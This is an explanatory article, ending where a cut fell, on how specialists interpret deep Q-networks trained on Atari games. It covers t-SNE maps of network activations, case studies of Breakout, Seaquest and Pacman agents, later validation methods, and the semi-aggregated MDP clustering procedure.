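# Explaining deep Q-networks to specialists: activation maps, extracted decision models, distilled policies and saliency

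## Deep Q-networks and what there is to explain

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward each available action will bring. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), where they trained such networks on seven Atari 2600 games using only the screen images and the score. Kumaran and Hassabis reported in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) that an improved DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games and scored above 75% of a professional player's level on more than half of the 49.

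Training of this kind produces a long list of numbers but no account of how the agent plays. To describe what a trained network has learned, specialists map its internal activity, fit small decision models to its recorded play, copy its behaviour into simpler models, and compute which pixels affect its estimates. What do these descriptions establish about the network, and for whom? A cluster map that helps a researcher find a bug may be uninformative to someone without a machine-learning background. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises this concern about one of the best-known techniques.

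### Breakout as a decision problem

In the game Breakout, a layer of bricks lines the top of the screen and a ball bounces between the bricks, the walls and a paddle that the player moves along the bottom. The player scores when the ball destroys a brick and loses a turn when the ball gets past the paddle.

Researchers model a game like this as a Markov decision process (MDP). The state, $s$, is the situation at one moment: the positions of the ball and paddle, the ball's direction, and the remaining bricks. The action, $a$, is a move the joystick allows. The reward, $r$, is the change in score that follows, and transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

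A single Breakout image does not meet that requirement, because it does not show which way the ball is moving. Mnih and colleagues therefore used the last four frames together as the state. To save computation, they also had the agent act only on every fourth frame. In Space Invaders it acted on every third frame instead, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible on every fourth. The designers' choice of input thus limits what any later explanation can find in the network.

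A policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. To compare policies one needs a single measure of success, and the usual one is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards discounted. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a brick that breaks 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a brick that breaks at once. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The Q-value under the best possible policy is $Q^*(s,a)$, and it obeys the Bellman equation:

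$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ ranges over the actions available there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in the game. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action the agent can take next.

### How the network learns

For a small problem one could keep every Q-value in a table and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly until the entries settled. Atari screens come in far too many arrangements for that, and a table would carry nothing over from one screen to a similar one. A DQN replaces the table with a network whose adjustable weights go by the single letter $\theta$. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, write the quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, as follows:

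$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y-Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right],\qquad\text{where}\quad y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over steps sampled uniformly at random from $D$, a memory of past play that stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. $Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the network's current estimate. The target, $y$, comes from the Bellman equation but uses an older copy of the weights, $\theta^-$. Suppose the network's estimate for "move left" is 2.0. The agent moves left, a brick breaks for a reward of 1, and the older copy's estimate for the best next action is 1.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 1.5 = 2.485$. The error is 0.485, and training shifts the weights slightly to reduce its square.

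This loss has no term for a brick, a tunnel or a plan. If a trained network represents anything like these, the representation arose because it helped to predict reward, and researchers have to look for it after training. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that the method does not guarantee that the estimates converge to the true values, so any explanation of a DQN's Q-value is an explanation of an estimate that may be wrong.

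Three engineering choices matter a good deal for the explanations that came later.

*Experience replay* means training on random draws from the memory $D$ instead of on the latest frames. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and an agent that learns only from the latest ones can get stuck in a feedback loop. If moving left currently looks best, nearly all its new data come from the left of the screen, and these data influence which move looks best next. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and drew 32 steps at a time. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that performance deteriorated severely without replay. With replay, training fits the network to situations that earlier, less skilled versions of the agent reached, as well as to those its final policy visits.

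The *target network* is the older copy $\theta^-$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes copying the current weights into it at fixed intervals of steps and keeping it unchanged in between. Without this delay, an update that raises the estimate for one state tends to raise the estimate for the next state too, so the target rises as the first estimate moves toward it.

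*Reward clipping* cuts every reward to the range −1 to 1. Scores differ enormously between games, and clipping let Mnih and colleagues use the same learning settings for all of them. They noted that it also prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. In the version of Pacman that Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied in *Graying the black box*, an ordinary brick earns 1 point, a bonus brick 5 and an occasional bonus box 100. After clipping, each is worth 1. Training therefore never made the box worth a detour, though a spectator who watches the agent pass it up may suspect that the network failed to recognise it. Any explanation of a DQN has to start from the clipped reward rather than the score on the screen.

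### From pixels to action values

The Atari console produces colour images of 210 by 160 pixels. Preprocessing turns them grey and shrinks them to 84 by 84, so a stack of four frames contains 28,224 numbers. The first three layers of the network are convolutional. Each slides a set of small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. The 2015 network has 32 filters in the first layer and 64 in each of the next two. A fully connected layer of 512 units then combines the responses from the whole screen. The output layer has one unit for each valid action, up to 18, so a single pass yields all the Q-values.

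Rusu and colleagues count 1,693,362 parameters in this network, of which about 1.6 million are the connections into the 512 units. People trying to explain DQNs have focused mostly on these units' activations, the numbers they produce for a given input. This focus makes sense because each Q-value is a weighted sum of the 512 activations plus a constant, so information from the screen can affect the agent's choice only through them.

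How similar two frames look is a poor predictor of how similar their Q-values are. Rusu and colleagues show two Pong frames that differ by a few pixels but receive different Q-values, and two very different Space Invaders frames that receive nearly the same Q-values.

A deep Q-network's output can be informative without any special technique. Mnih and colleagues plotted the highest Q-value over 30 frames of Seaquest, a submarine game. The value jumped when an enemy appeared on the left, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back once the enemy was gone. This is good evidence that the estimate follows events in the game, but it does not show what in the image drove the estimate, and one chosen stretch of 30 frames cannot show how often the pattern holds. The same network design also played some games much better than others. The 2013 agent averaged 168 points on Breakout,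 against 31 for an expert human, but 1,705 on Seaquest, against 28,010. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well, even though the design and training procedure were the same. Findings about a Breakout network therefore do not automatically hold for a Pacman network.

### Two older ways to shrink a decision problem

In principle, one could explain an agent by drawing its MDP as a graph, with a dot for every state and an arrow for every action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) explains that such a graph would be hopeless for a human reader because it has too many dots and the plans run through too many tiny steps. Reinforcement learning already had a remedy for each problem, though researchers had developed these remedies mostly to make planning and learning more efficient.

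State aggregation shrinks an MDP by assigning every original state to a cluster. The clusters become the states of a smaller MDP, whose rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages over the members. The result depends on which states count as alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies several criteria, one of which merges two states only if their optimal Q-values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. A larger $\varepsilon$ permits fewer and rougher clusters, while $\varepsilon = 0$ merges only states with equal optimal Q-values. Merging states that look alike would be much riskier. In Seaquest, surfacing refills the air supply if the submarine has picked up a diver and loses a life if it hasn't, but only a few pixels show whether a diver is on board.

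Skills shorten the plans. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call them options and define each by the states where it can start, the policy it follows, and a condition that ends it. Their example is a gridworld, a floor plan of square cells, with four rooms joined by hallways. A single action moves the agent one cell, but in an unintended direction a third of the time. A skill takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two exits. When the goal was a hallway, planning with single actions spread correct values outward by one cell per round of calculation, whereas planning with skills covered all four rooms in two rounds. The skills have to suit the task, though. The hallway skills alone could never reach a goal in the middle of a room.

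Zahavy and colleagues use another gridworld to show how the two ideas interact. The agent has to reach a ball and come back, so its state consists of its position $(x, y)$ and a marker $b$, which is 0 before it reaches the ball and 1 afterwards. The outward and return routes overlap, so clustering the states by position alone puts states from both journeys in the same cluster, and the agent's behaviour there looks random. The merged model is also no longer Markov, because the next move depends on whether the agent has already reached the ball, which the cluster does not record. The remedy is to plot every state with $b = 1$ at $(2L - x, y)$, where $L$ is the width of the maze. This places the return journey beside the outward one as its mirror image, and the clusters then match the two skills.

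Zahavy and colleagues chose that transformation by hand, knowing what the agent was doing. They also make the more ambitious claim that a DQN learns a comparable separation by itself, in its 512 activations. If so, one can cluster the activations and identify the agent's skills from the movements between clusters. Their semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP) is based on this idea.

### Four questions an explanation may answer

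Kumaran and Hassabis describe how the Breakout agent learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall, so that the ball could get behind the bricks and knock them out from there. They call such strategies surprisingly far-sighted. Recorded games can show whether the agent digs tunnels, but they can't settle whether the strategy is far-sighted. Zahavy and colleagues observe that discounting itself favours the tunnel, because a ball trapped above the wall earns many rewards in quick succession. Two separate questions are whether the network represents a tunnel as such and how the agent would perform if the wall looked different.

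*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers more than 250 papers, found no consensus on how to classify such questions. Two distinctions recur, and *TREX* (2026) still uses both. The first is between global explanations, which cover the agent's overall behaviour, and local ones, which cover a particular decision. The second is between intrinsic explanations, which come from models built to be readable, and post-hoc ones, which come from a separate method applied after training. The techniques for DQNs are post-hoc, but sorting them by what a person wants to know makes it easier to weigh the evidence.

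To explain what the agent does over a whole game, the SAMDP uses a graph of clusters and skills, while policy distillation trains a simpler model to make the same choices. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) notes that the more understandable substitute usually performs worse than the original.

A narrower question is why the agent moved left at a given moment. The usual tool for answering it is a saliency map, which shows the pixels that the network's output was most sensitive to at that moment.

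Two networks could play identically but represent the game differently internally. To study what a network represents, researchers use t-SNE, a method that plots its activations in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close, and then look for what neighbouring game states have in common.

Anyone thinking of relying on an agent probably cares most about whether it will fail, and a fluent account of its past behaviour may not help them predict that. If the whole decision problem is small enough to write down, a computer can calculate how likely failure is. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) does this for policies that choose treatments for sepsis. A program calculates the probability that a patient survives under the policy, then repeats the calculation with one input disconnected from the network to see how much that input mattered. Atari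 games have too many states to write down, so Zahavy and colleagues worked from recorded games. They used their SAMDP to judge when an agent's play had begun to resemble its worst games more than its best.

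## Case studies: reading a map of the network's activations

Researchers can treat the 512 activations of a DQN's last hidden layer as the coordinates of a point, so that a long run of play becomes a cloud of points in 512 dimensions. Situations to which the network responds similarly should lie close together. t-SNE flattens the cloud into a map, and how much they can conclude from it depends on what the flattening preserves.

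### How t-SNE draws a map

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced the method in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. Let $x_i$ be the activations for game state $i$, and $y_i$ its position on the map. The program first turns the distances between activations into probabilities. Imagine that each point picks one neighbour at random, and that nearer points have a better chance, following a bell curve centred on the point that is picking. The probability that $i$ picks $j$ is

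$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The width of the curve, $\sigma_i$, differs from point to point, because dense parts of the cloud call for a narrower curve than sparse ones. The user sets a single number, the perplexity, and the program searches for the width that produces it at each point:

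$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i)=2^{H(P_i)},\qquad H(P_i)=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

$H(P_i)$ is the entropy, which measures how widely the choice is spread. If the choice is spread evenly over exactly 30 points, the perplexity is 30. Perplexity is roughly the effective number of neighbours, and typical values run from 5 to 50. Baram and colleagues used 30 for Atari maps of 120,000 states, so a state's effective neighbourhood is about one state in 4,000. Many of these neighbours are probably the moments just before and after it in the same game.

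The program then averages the two directions, where $n$ is the number of points:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

This gives even an outlier enough weight to get a definite place on the map. For the map itself, t-SNE computes similarities with a different curve, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

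The map uses a Student-t curve instead of a bell curve because two dimensions have too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, and no flat map can reproduce that. If the map gets the small distances right, it has to put moderately distant points much too far away, and under a bell curve the many weak pulls on those points would draw all the points into the middle. The Student-t curve falls off far more slowly (it has a "heavy tail"), so a moderate distance in the original space can become a large one on the map without creating such a pull. Before the division by the total, the bell curve $\exp(-d^2)$ drops to a hundredth of its peak at a distance of about 2.1, and the Student-t curve does so at about 9.9. Much of the white space between the islands on a t-SNE map comes from this choice of curve.

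What remains is to move the map points until the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$ as well as possible. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$C=\sum_i\sum_j p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The t-SNE loss rises more when similar points are separated than when dissimilar points are placed together. Suppose a pair has $p=0.1$ but sits so far apart on the map that $q=0.01$. The pair adds $0.1\times\ln 10\approx 0.23$ to the loss. With the numbers swapped, the pair's own term is about −0.02, and the error raises the loss only because all the $q_{ij}$ must add up to 1, so a higher $q$ for this pair leaves less for the others. However, the Student-t curve adds some repulsion between dissimilar points that land close together.

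The program starts from random positions and repeatedly shifts each point downhill along the gradient

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i}=4\sum_j (p_{ij}-q_{ij})(y_i-y_j)\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}$$

Each pair acts like a spring, pulling when the two points are too far apart for their similarity and pushing when they are too close. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 iterations, and for the first 50 they multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4 so that tight, widely separated clusters would form early. They acknowledged that the procedure can produce different maps on different runs, but said the quality hardly varied.

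Labels provided a good way to check the t-SNE map of 6,000 images of handwritten digits. t-SNE separated the ten digits almost perfectly without using the labels, which were used only to colour the points afterwards. Atari states come with no such labels, so most of the work in the DQN case studies went into inventing them.

The formulas also contain nothing about time, reward or the rules of the game. The distance between two islands is not a reliable measure of anything, but *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review of how researchers use such maps, found that they commonly interpret it as one. The islands themselves can be misleading too, as *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows mathematically.

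### From 120,000 game states to a picture

Mnih and colleagues applied t-SNE to a DQN's activations in their 2015 *Nature* paper on the improved agent. Zahavy and colleagues turned the idea into a working method. The 2016 conference version of their study, by Tom Zahavy, Nir Ben-Zrihem and Shie Mannor, covers Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman.

The researchers trained a DQN on each game and then let it play. For every state it visited, they stored the 512 activations, the screen image, and the gradients needed for a saliency map. With 120,000 states there are about 7.2 billion pairs of states, far too many for the standard t-SNE algorithm, which becomes impractical much beyond 10,000 points. They therefore used a faster approximation. Before running it, they reduced the 512 activations to 50 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions along which the data vary most.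 The original t-SNE paper, by van der Maaten and Hinton, did the same in all its experiments, going down to 30 dimensions to save time and suppress noise. A reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the study, called the step strange and wrongly said it was "definitely not what was done in the original t-SNE paper".

The result is a scatter of unlabelled dots. To make sense of it, Zahavy and his co-authors built a viewer. Clicking on a dot brings up the screen image, and buttons step forwards or backwards through the game. The analyst can colour the dots by things the run records anyway, such as the value estimate, the time, the reward or the action. More important were features that the researchers programmed by hand for each game, extracting them from the raw frames:

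| Game | Hand-made features |
|---|---|
| Breakout | Paddle position; ball position and direction; number of missing bricks; whether a tunnel exists |
| Seaquest | Submarine position; whether it is rising or diving; oxygen level; number of enemies; divers available to collect; divers on board; lives |
| Pacman | Position and direction; bricks left; distance to the nearest ghost; lives; whether the ghosts are vulnerable; whether the bonus box is visible |

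Some of these features require judgement. The tunnel feature, for instance, is an approximation that counts a tunnel as present when at least one column of bricks is clear. Zahavy and colleagues found that colouring and filtering the map by such features revealed patterns they could not otherwise see, but said the drawback was the manual work.

To follow the play over time, they drew arrows between successive states on a three-dimensional version of the map. When the agent entered and left a group of clusters at clear points, they called the group a skill and tried to describe its starting and stopping rules in words.

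### Breakout: the tunnel and the emulator bug

The Breakout map has nine numbered clusters. In clusters 1 to 3, the agent is digging a tunnel at the left edge of the wall. The ball is heading for the tunnel in cluster 1, on the right of the screen in cluster 2, and bouncing back after hitting bricks in cluster 3. The value estimate rises as fewer bricks remain in the tunnel and peaks when the tunnel opens, just before a run of quick rewards. The agent then moves to clusters 4 to 7, which differ in whether the ball is above or below the bricks. All the arrows from the first group to the second pass through a single spot on the three-dimensional map. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the agent has a two-stage policy of digging on the left and then keeping the ball above the wall, and that digging is a skill that ends when the tunnel is complete.

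The reading fits the pictures, but part of what makes it look convincing follows from the rules of Breakout. Bricks do not grow back during a screen, so any player who opens a tunnel goes from "no tunnel" to "tunnel" once, when the last brick in the column breaks, and can't go back until the next screen or game. A clumsy player's states would show a similar one-way passage. The agent's digging on the left is better evidence of a learned habit, and it can be seen on a recording.

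Cluster 7 contains states caused by a bug in the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console, which sometimes lets the ball pass through a tunnel that still has bricks in it. The network's value estimates for these states are as high as those for the other tunnel clusters. Zahavy and colleagues took this to mean that the network's representation reflects the dynamics of the game and not only the pixels. The high values do suggest that the network learned to associate getting the ball behind the wall with the rewards that follow. The separate cluster is weaker evidence, since a ball above an unfinished tunnel also looks different from a ball above a finished one. A map of the raw frames, drawn the same way, would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

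Colouring the map by time exposed a fault. The agent kept returning to states with only a few bricks left, because the ball had fallen into a fixed pattern of bounces that missed them. A designer can act on this sort of finding, and it needs little interpretation. Agents of the time also tended to stop at around 450 of a possible 896 points, just after clearing the first of two identical screens. The researchers tried to explain this with saliency maps of the score display.

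### Seaquest: oxygen without divers

The study included Seaquest because DQNs play it badly, scoring about 5,000 points compared with about 100,000 for human experts. Shooting an enemy earns points immediately, whereas rescuing divers earns points only when the submarine surfaces with six of them on board.

The map divides mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine is carrying a diver. The value estimates are similar across clusters and vary with the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies. They do not rise when there is a diver to collect, when one is on board, or when the submarine is about to refill its oxygen. Filtering by the hand-made features showed that the agent never had more than two divers and never visited the bottom third of the screen.

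Zahavy and colleagues pieced together the policy from all this. The agent kills as many enemies as it can while avoiding their fire. If it has no diver when the oxygen runs low, it rises almost to the surface and keeps shooting there, but it has learned not to surface completely, because it would lose a life. If it has a diver, it follows what they call a refuelling skill, which it enters at one of two places on the map, depending on how much oxygen it had when it picked up the diver. It keeps shooting until the oxygen becomes critical and then ascends, and every path passes through the same final cluster before the tank refills. The skill is imperfect, because in a second refuelling cluster the submarine goes up for air without having used the oxygen it had.

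The two most striking facts, about the divers and the sea floor, could have been found without the activations, using only the recorded games and a program that reads the submarine's position. The activations do show that the network distinguishes states with a diver on board from states without one, because the two lie in different regions of the map even though they differ by only a few pixels. This doesn't establish that the network treats divers as worth collecting, and the researchers took their saliency maps to suggest that it sometimes treats a free-floating diver as an enemy.

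### Pacman: a fixed route and an undervalued box

In Pacman, the clusters divide by the number of bricks left and by value, and the states within a cluster share a pattern of bricks and a location. The agent starts by heading for the bonus brick in the bottom-left corner, then takes the ones at the top right, bottom right and top left. In one cluster it hides from the ghosts in the top-left corner. A histogram showed that it collected the bonus bricks at very specific times and in a fixed order. Zahavy and colleagues inferred that the policy is organised around locations, as in a maze, with the bonus bricks as targets.

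A fixed order may, however, show only that the agent repeats one successful route. Baram and colleagues treat Atari games as deterministic, and in their runs the agent chose its actions at random only 5% of the time, so games that begin alike will tend to unfold alike. Testing whether the agent is aiming for bonus bricks would require starting it somewhere else or moving the bricks.

The bonus box is the most instructive case because the researchers appear to have changed their interpretation of it. States in which the box is visible form a separate cluster with a low value estimate. In the draft sent to reviewers, as one of them quotes it, the researchers took the low value as a sign that the agent "did not learn the right value function yet". The ICML reviewer asked whether the network had trained on clipped rewards, in which case the size of the bonus would hardly matter. In the published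 study, the researchers write that the effects of reward clipping "can be clearly seen" in this cluster.

The cluster and its colour support both accounts equally well, and choosing between them required knowledge of the training procedure. The second account is surely better, but clipping only makes the box worth the same as an ordinary brick, so it doesn't explain why these states have lower values than others. That difference may depend on how many bricks remain or where the ghosts are.

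### The first and last moments of a game

Initial and terminal states need special handling in a DQN. At the start of a game there are no earlier frames to fill the stack of four, so the program pads it with blank ones. At the end there is no next state, so the training target contains only the final reward, with no estimate of future reward. Zahavy and colleagues coloured the maps to check whether this handling works. In all three games, the terminal states clustered in one zone. The initial states also clustered tightly, but the researchers describe their value estimates as wrong. They suggested filling the stack with copies of the first frame instead of blanks.

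An ICML reviewer of the draft asked "how can you tell" that the values are wrong, and why the suggested change would work any better. The published version answers neither question. The researchers had recorded whole games, so they could have tested the values directly by comparing each initial estimate with the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect. The grouping is also not very surprising, because a stack containing blank frames looks unlike anything else in the game, and in Seaquest the terminal states are those in which the submarine turns black and white, dissolves into drops or disappears.

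### What the specialist supplies

Each reading depends heavily on the analyst's knowledge and choices. "Rises almost to the surface" is a finding only to someone who knows that surfacing without a diver loses a life. Someone also chose to extract the oxygen level and not, for example, the time since the last shot, and the analyst will not see a pattern that matches none of the extracted features. The analyst also decides where one cluster ends and the next begins. On the Seaquest map, a single cluster number appears in several separate places, and an ICML reviewer pointed out that related states can spread over several clusters with unclear boundaries. The same reviewer found the results convincing and thought the tool could be faster than watching many replays, but called it "largely a manual process". Another ICML reviewer, who had not used such maps before, found them difficult to interpret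 and could not tell what the colours meant, which shows that even specialists can need the map explained.

The strongest criticism of the approach came from two of the researchers who developed it. Within months Zahavy and Mannor, now working with Nir Baram, described it as tedious and in need of "careful inspection as well as an experienced eye". They added that no quantitative evidence supported the claim to have observed skills. Baram and colleagues then used an algorithm to do the clustering.

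Zahavy and colleagues wrote that the agent, once in the tunnel clusters, stays there until the tunnel is complete, but they gave no count to support this. They also didn't report whether a second analyst would have drawn the same boundaries. Nor did they have a comparison network to test their boldest claim, made in the abstract, that DQNs group states into a hierarchy and that this explains their success. They found clusters and a skill in Seaquest, where the DQN does badly, as well as in Breakout, where it does well. If the structure appears in both cases, it cannot explain the difference in performance. Maps of networks that failed to learn, or of the same network before training, would help test the claim.

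The method is rather more useful as a debugging aid. The endless bouncing in Breakout, the unexplored sea floor and the early trips for air are specific faults that anyone can confirm by watching the agent play.

### Maps and checks since 2025

Researchers still draw such maps, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists the 2016 method among the field's tools for visual analysis. The newer studies cover other agents and tasks, so they can't confirm the readings of the three Atari networks, but they include several checks that those readings lacked.

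One improvement is to measure how well the clusters separate. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maps the activity of five agents with UMAP, a relative of t-SNE, and reports two scores. The silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and higher is better. The Davies-Bouldin score compares the spread within clusters to the gaps between them, and lower is better. A DQN came last on both, with 0.28 and 1.46, against 0.46 and 0.83 for the best agent. Its map was diffuse and tangled, unlike the distinct clusters of 2016, and it also performed poorly on the task. DQN training evidently doesn't always produce neat clusters. The scores only measure how well clusters separate, so a well-separated cluster can still be mislabeled.

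In *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025) study an agent's internal space directly instead of using a flat map. The agent collects coins while dodging spotlights, and they measure how quickly volume grows with distance around points in its internal space. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by four in two dimensions and by eight in three, so the growth rate gives a local dimension. This dimension varied from place to place, which means that the space is not a manifold, a shape with the same number of dimensions everywhere. Zahavy and colleagues had described a DQN's features as separate "sub-manifolds", based on a t-SNE picture. Measuring volume growth offers a way to test that sort of claim in the original space, but it doesn't show what the regions mean.

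The choice of clusters can also follow a stated rule. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) object that the 2016 clustering did not explicitly take account of how states follow one another. (The arrows came afterwards.) They recorded 5,000 states from a simulated running robot, tried every number of clusters $K$ from 2 to 20, and kept the one with the lowest transition entropy:

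$$H_c(K)=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p(i)\sum_{j=1}^{K}p(j\mid i)\log p(j\mid i)$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of states in cluster $i$ and $p(j\mid i)$ is the chance that the next state falls in cluster $j$. The lower the entropy, the easier it is to predict the next cluster from the current one. Entropy was lowest with ten clusters, which recur in a roughly periodic order. Yasui and colleagues conclude that the policy "internally acquires" phases, but their data don't establish this. They mapped the robot's posture and joint speeds, not the network's activations, and anything that runs steadily will repeat its postures in order. The transitions are also orderly partly because they chose the number of clusters that minimized the entropy.

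Other researchers have tried to identify what a network represents without judging a map by eye. The simplest method is the linear probe, which *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The analyst picks a concept with a few possible values, such as the number of empty targets, and trains a classifier to predict the value from the activations $g$. For each value $k$, the classifier learns a list of weights $w_k$ and computes the score $w_k^{\top}g$. Unlike a coloured map, a probe can fail by predicting the wrong value. For Seaquest, one could train a probe to detect a diver on board and test it on games it had not seen, though the analyst would still have to think of the concept first.

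Sparse autoencoders partly remove that need. These networks learn to express a set of activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies one to an agent that has to work out a hidden rule, then scores the learned features against concepts that people defined, such as the shape the agent selected. A feature scores well if it is active in many of the decisions that involve the concept and in few others. The 2016 study lacked this kind of count. However, the training also rewarded the features for predicting the agent's actions, so some link between features and behaviour was built in. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to make a map. It collects a language model's activations on tic-tac-toe boards, keeps only a chosen group of features, rebuilds the activations from those and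 runs t-SNE on the result. The map is cleaner, but the analyst now chooses the features as well as the labels, and the map still needs a separate check.

None of this shows that an agent uses what the analyst has found. Testing that requires changing something and observing the effect. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns concepts to single units in an agent that lands a spacecraft. One unit responded when the craft was to the right of the pad. Moving the craft from 0.27 on the right to 0.24 on the left changed the unit's activation from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent switched from its left engine to its main one. This matched the prediction, but moving the craft changes the input to the whole network, so other units may have caused the switch.

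*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) comes closer because it changes the hidden activity itself. The network is a world model that predicts the next screens of Breakout and Pong. Pushing its activity along the direction that a probe had linked to the ball or the paddle changed the predictions, and the size of the change had a correlation of 0.97 with the size of the push. The effect was about 16 times as large for the paddle's horizontal position as for the ball, a difference in importance that a map of clusters could not have shown.

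*Prism* (2026) tests the concepts used by a Go-playing agent, which are the nearest equivalent to the clusters. The agent assigns each position to one of 64 concepts as a step in choosing its move. In 500 positions, the experimenters replaced the assigned concept with five alternatives and recorded how often the move changed. They also disabled each concept in turn by substituting random legal moves whenever it came up. The agent normally won every game against the program GnuGo, but disabling one concept, which was active in 15.4% of positions, cut its win rate to 51.8%. Disabling any of three others lowered the win rate by 7 to 9 percentage points, and each of the remaining 60 lowered it by less than 5. Removing three of the concepts improved the agent's play. These experiments were possible because the agent is designed to make its decisions through the concepts, whereas an analyst draws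 the clusters on a t-SNE map afterwards and a DQN's decisions do not pass through them. A similar test of the tunnel skill would require altering the 512 activations so that a digging state moved into another cluster, and checking whether the agent stopped digging.

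## Fitting a small decision model to recorded play

Zahavy and colleagues followed the arrows on their Breakout map by eye and did not count how often the agent went from digging its tunnel to playing above the wall. A semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP) measures how often such transitions occur. It reduces 120,000 recorded game states to a graph of about 20 clusters and labels each arrow with the share of the agent's departures from a cluster that took that route. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor published a short version, *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), covering Breakout and Pacman. Baram and colleagues added Seaquest and an experiment on stopping bad games, and Zahavy and colleagues included the method in the extended version of their study.

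### Why the model needs both clusters and skills

With state aggregation alone, plans are still hundreds of joystick moves long. Using only skills leaves 120,000 points on the graph and requires someone to know what the skills are, which nobody does for a trained DQN.

The SAMDP gets its skills from the clusters. A skill is whatever the agent does between entering one cluster, $c_i$, and arriving in a different one, $c_j$:

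$$\sigma_{ij}=\langle c_i,\ \pi_{i,j},\ c_j\rangle$$

The middle term, $\pi_{i,j}$, is the agent's behaviour on the way, which the model does not specify. This definition avoids a difficult search for skills, but every boundary between clusters then creates skills. If the clustering cuts one smooth manoeuvre in half, the graph will show two skills. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the clustering carry over into the skills. They argue that the approach works when the agent rarely moves between clusters, and that a DQN's activations have this property.

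### From recorded states to a graph

The procedure starts from the t-SNE map of the last hidden layer. Each game state is represented by three numbers, its two map coordinates and the network's value estimate, all rescaled to have the same spread. Zahavy and colleagues also tried clustering the activations directly, but preferred the map because it was fast and gave good results. However, the clustering depends on distances, which are unreliable on a t-SNE map. Including the value estimate also guarantees that the clusters will differ in value to some degree, so seeing such differences in the graph is not a discovery about the network.

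The clustering algorithm is a modified form of K-means. In the ordinary version, the analyst chooses a number of clusters, $K$, and the program places $K$ centres on the map. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the clusters settle. Ordinary K-means ignores the order in which the agent visited the states. The modified version assigns a point by looking at its neighbours in time as well:

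$$c(x_t)=\arg\min_i\sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w}\lVert x_j-\mu_i\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\mu_i$ is the centre of cluster $i$, and $w$ is the number of steps included on each side of $t$. Suppose a one-dimensional map has centres at 0 and 10, and the agent passes through positions 9, 4 and 9. On its own, the middle point would be assigned to the centre at 0, since its squared distances to the two centres are 16 and 36. With $w=1$, the sums over all three points are 178 for the centre at 0 and 38 for the centre at 10, so the middle point is assigned to the centre at 10, like its neighbours. This prevents a brief excursion from showing up as two extra skills.

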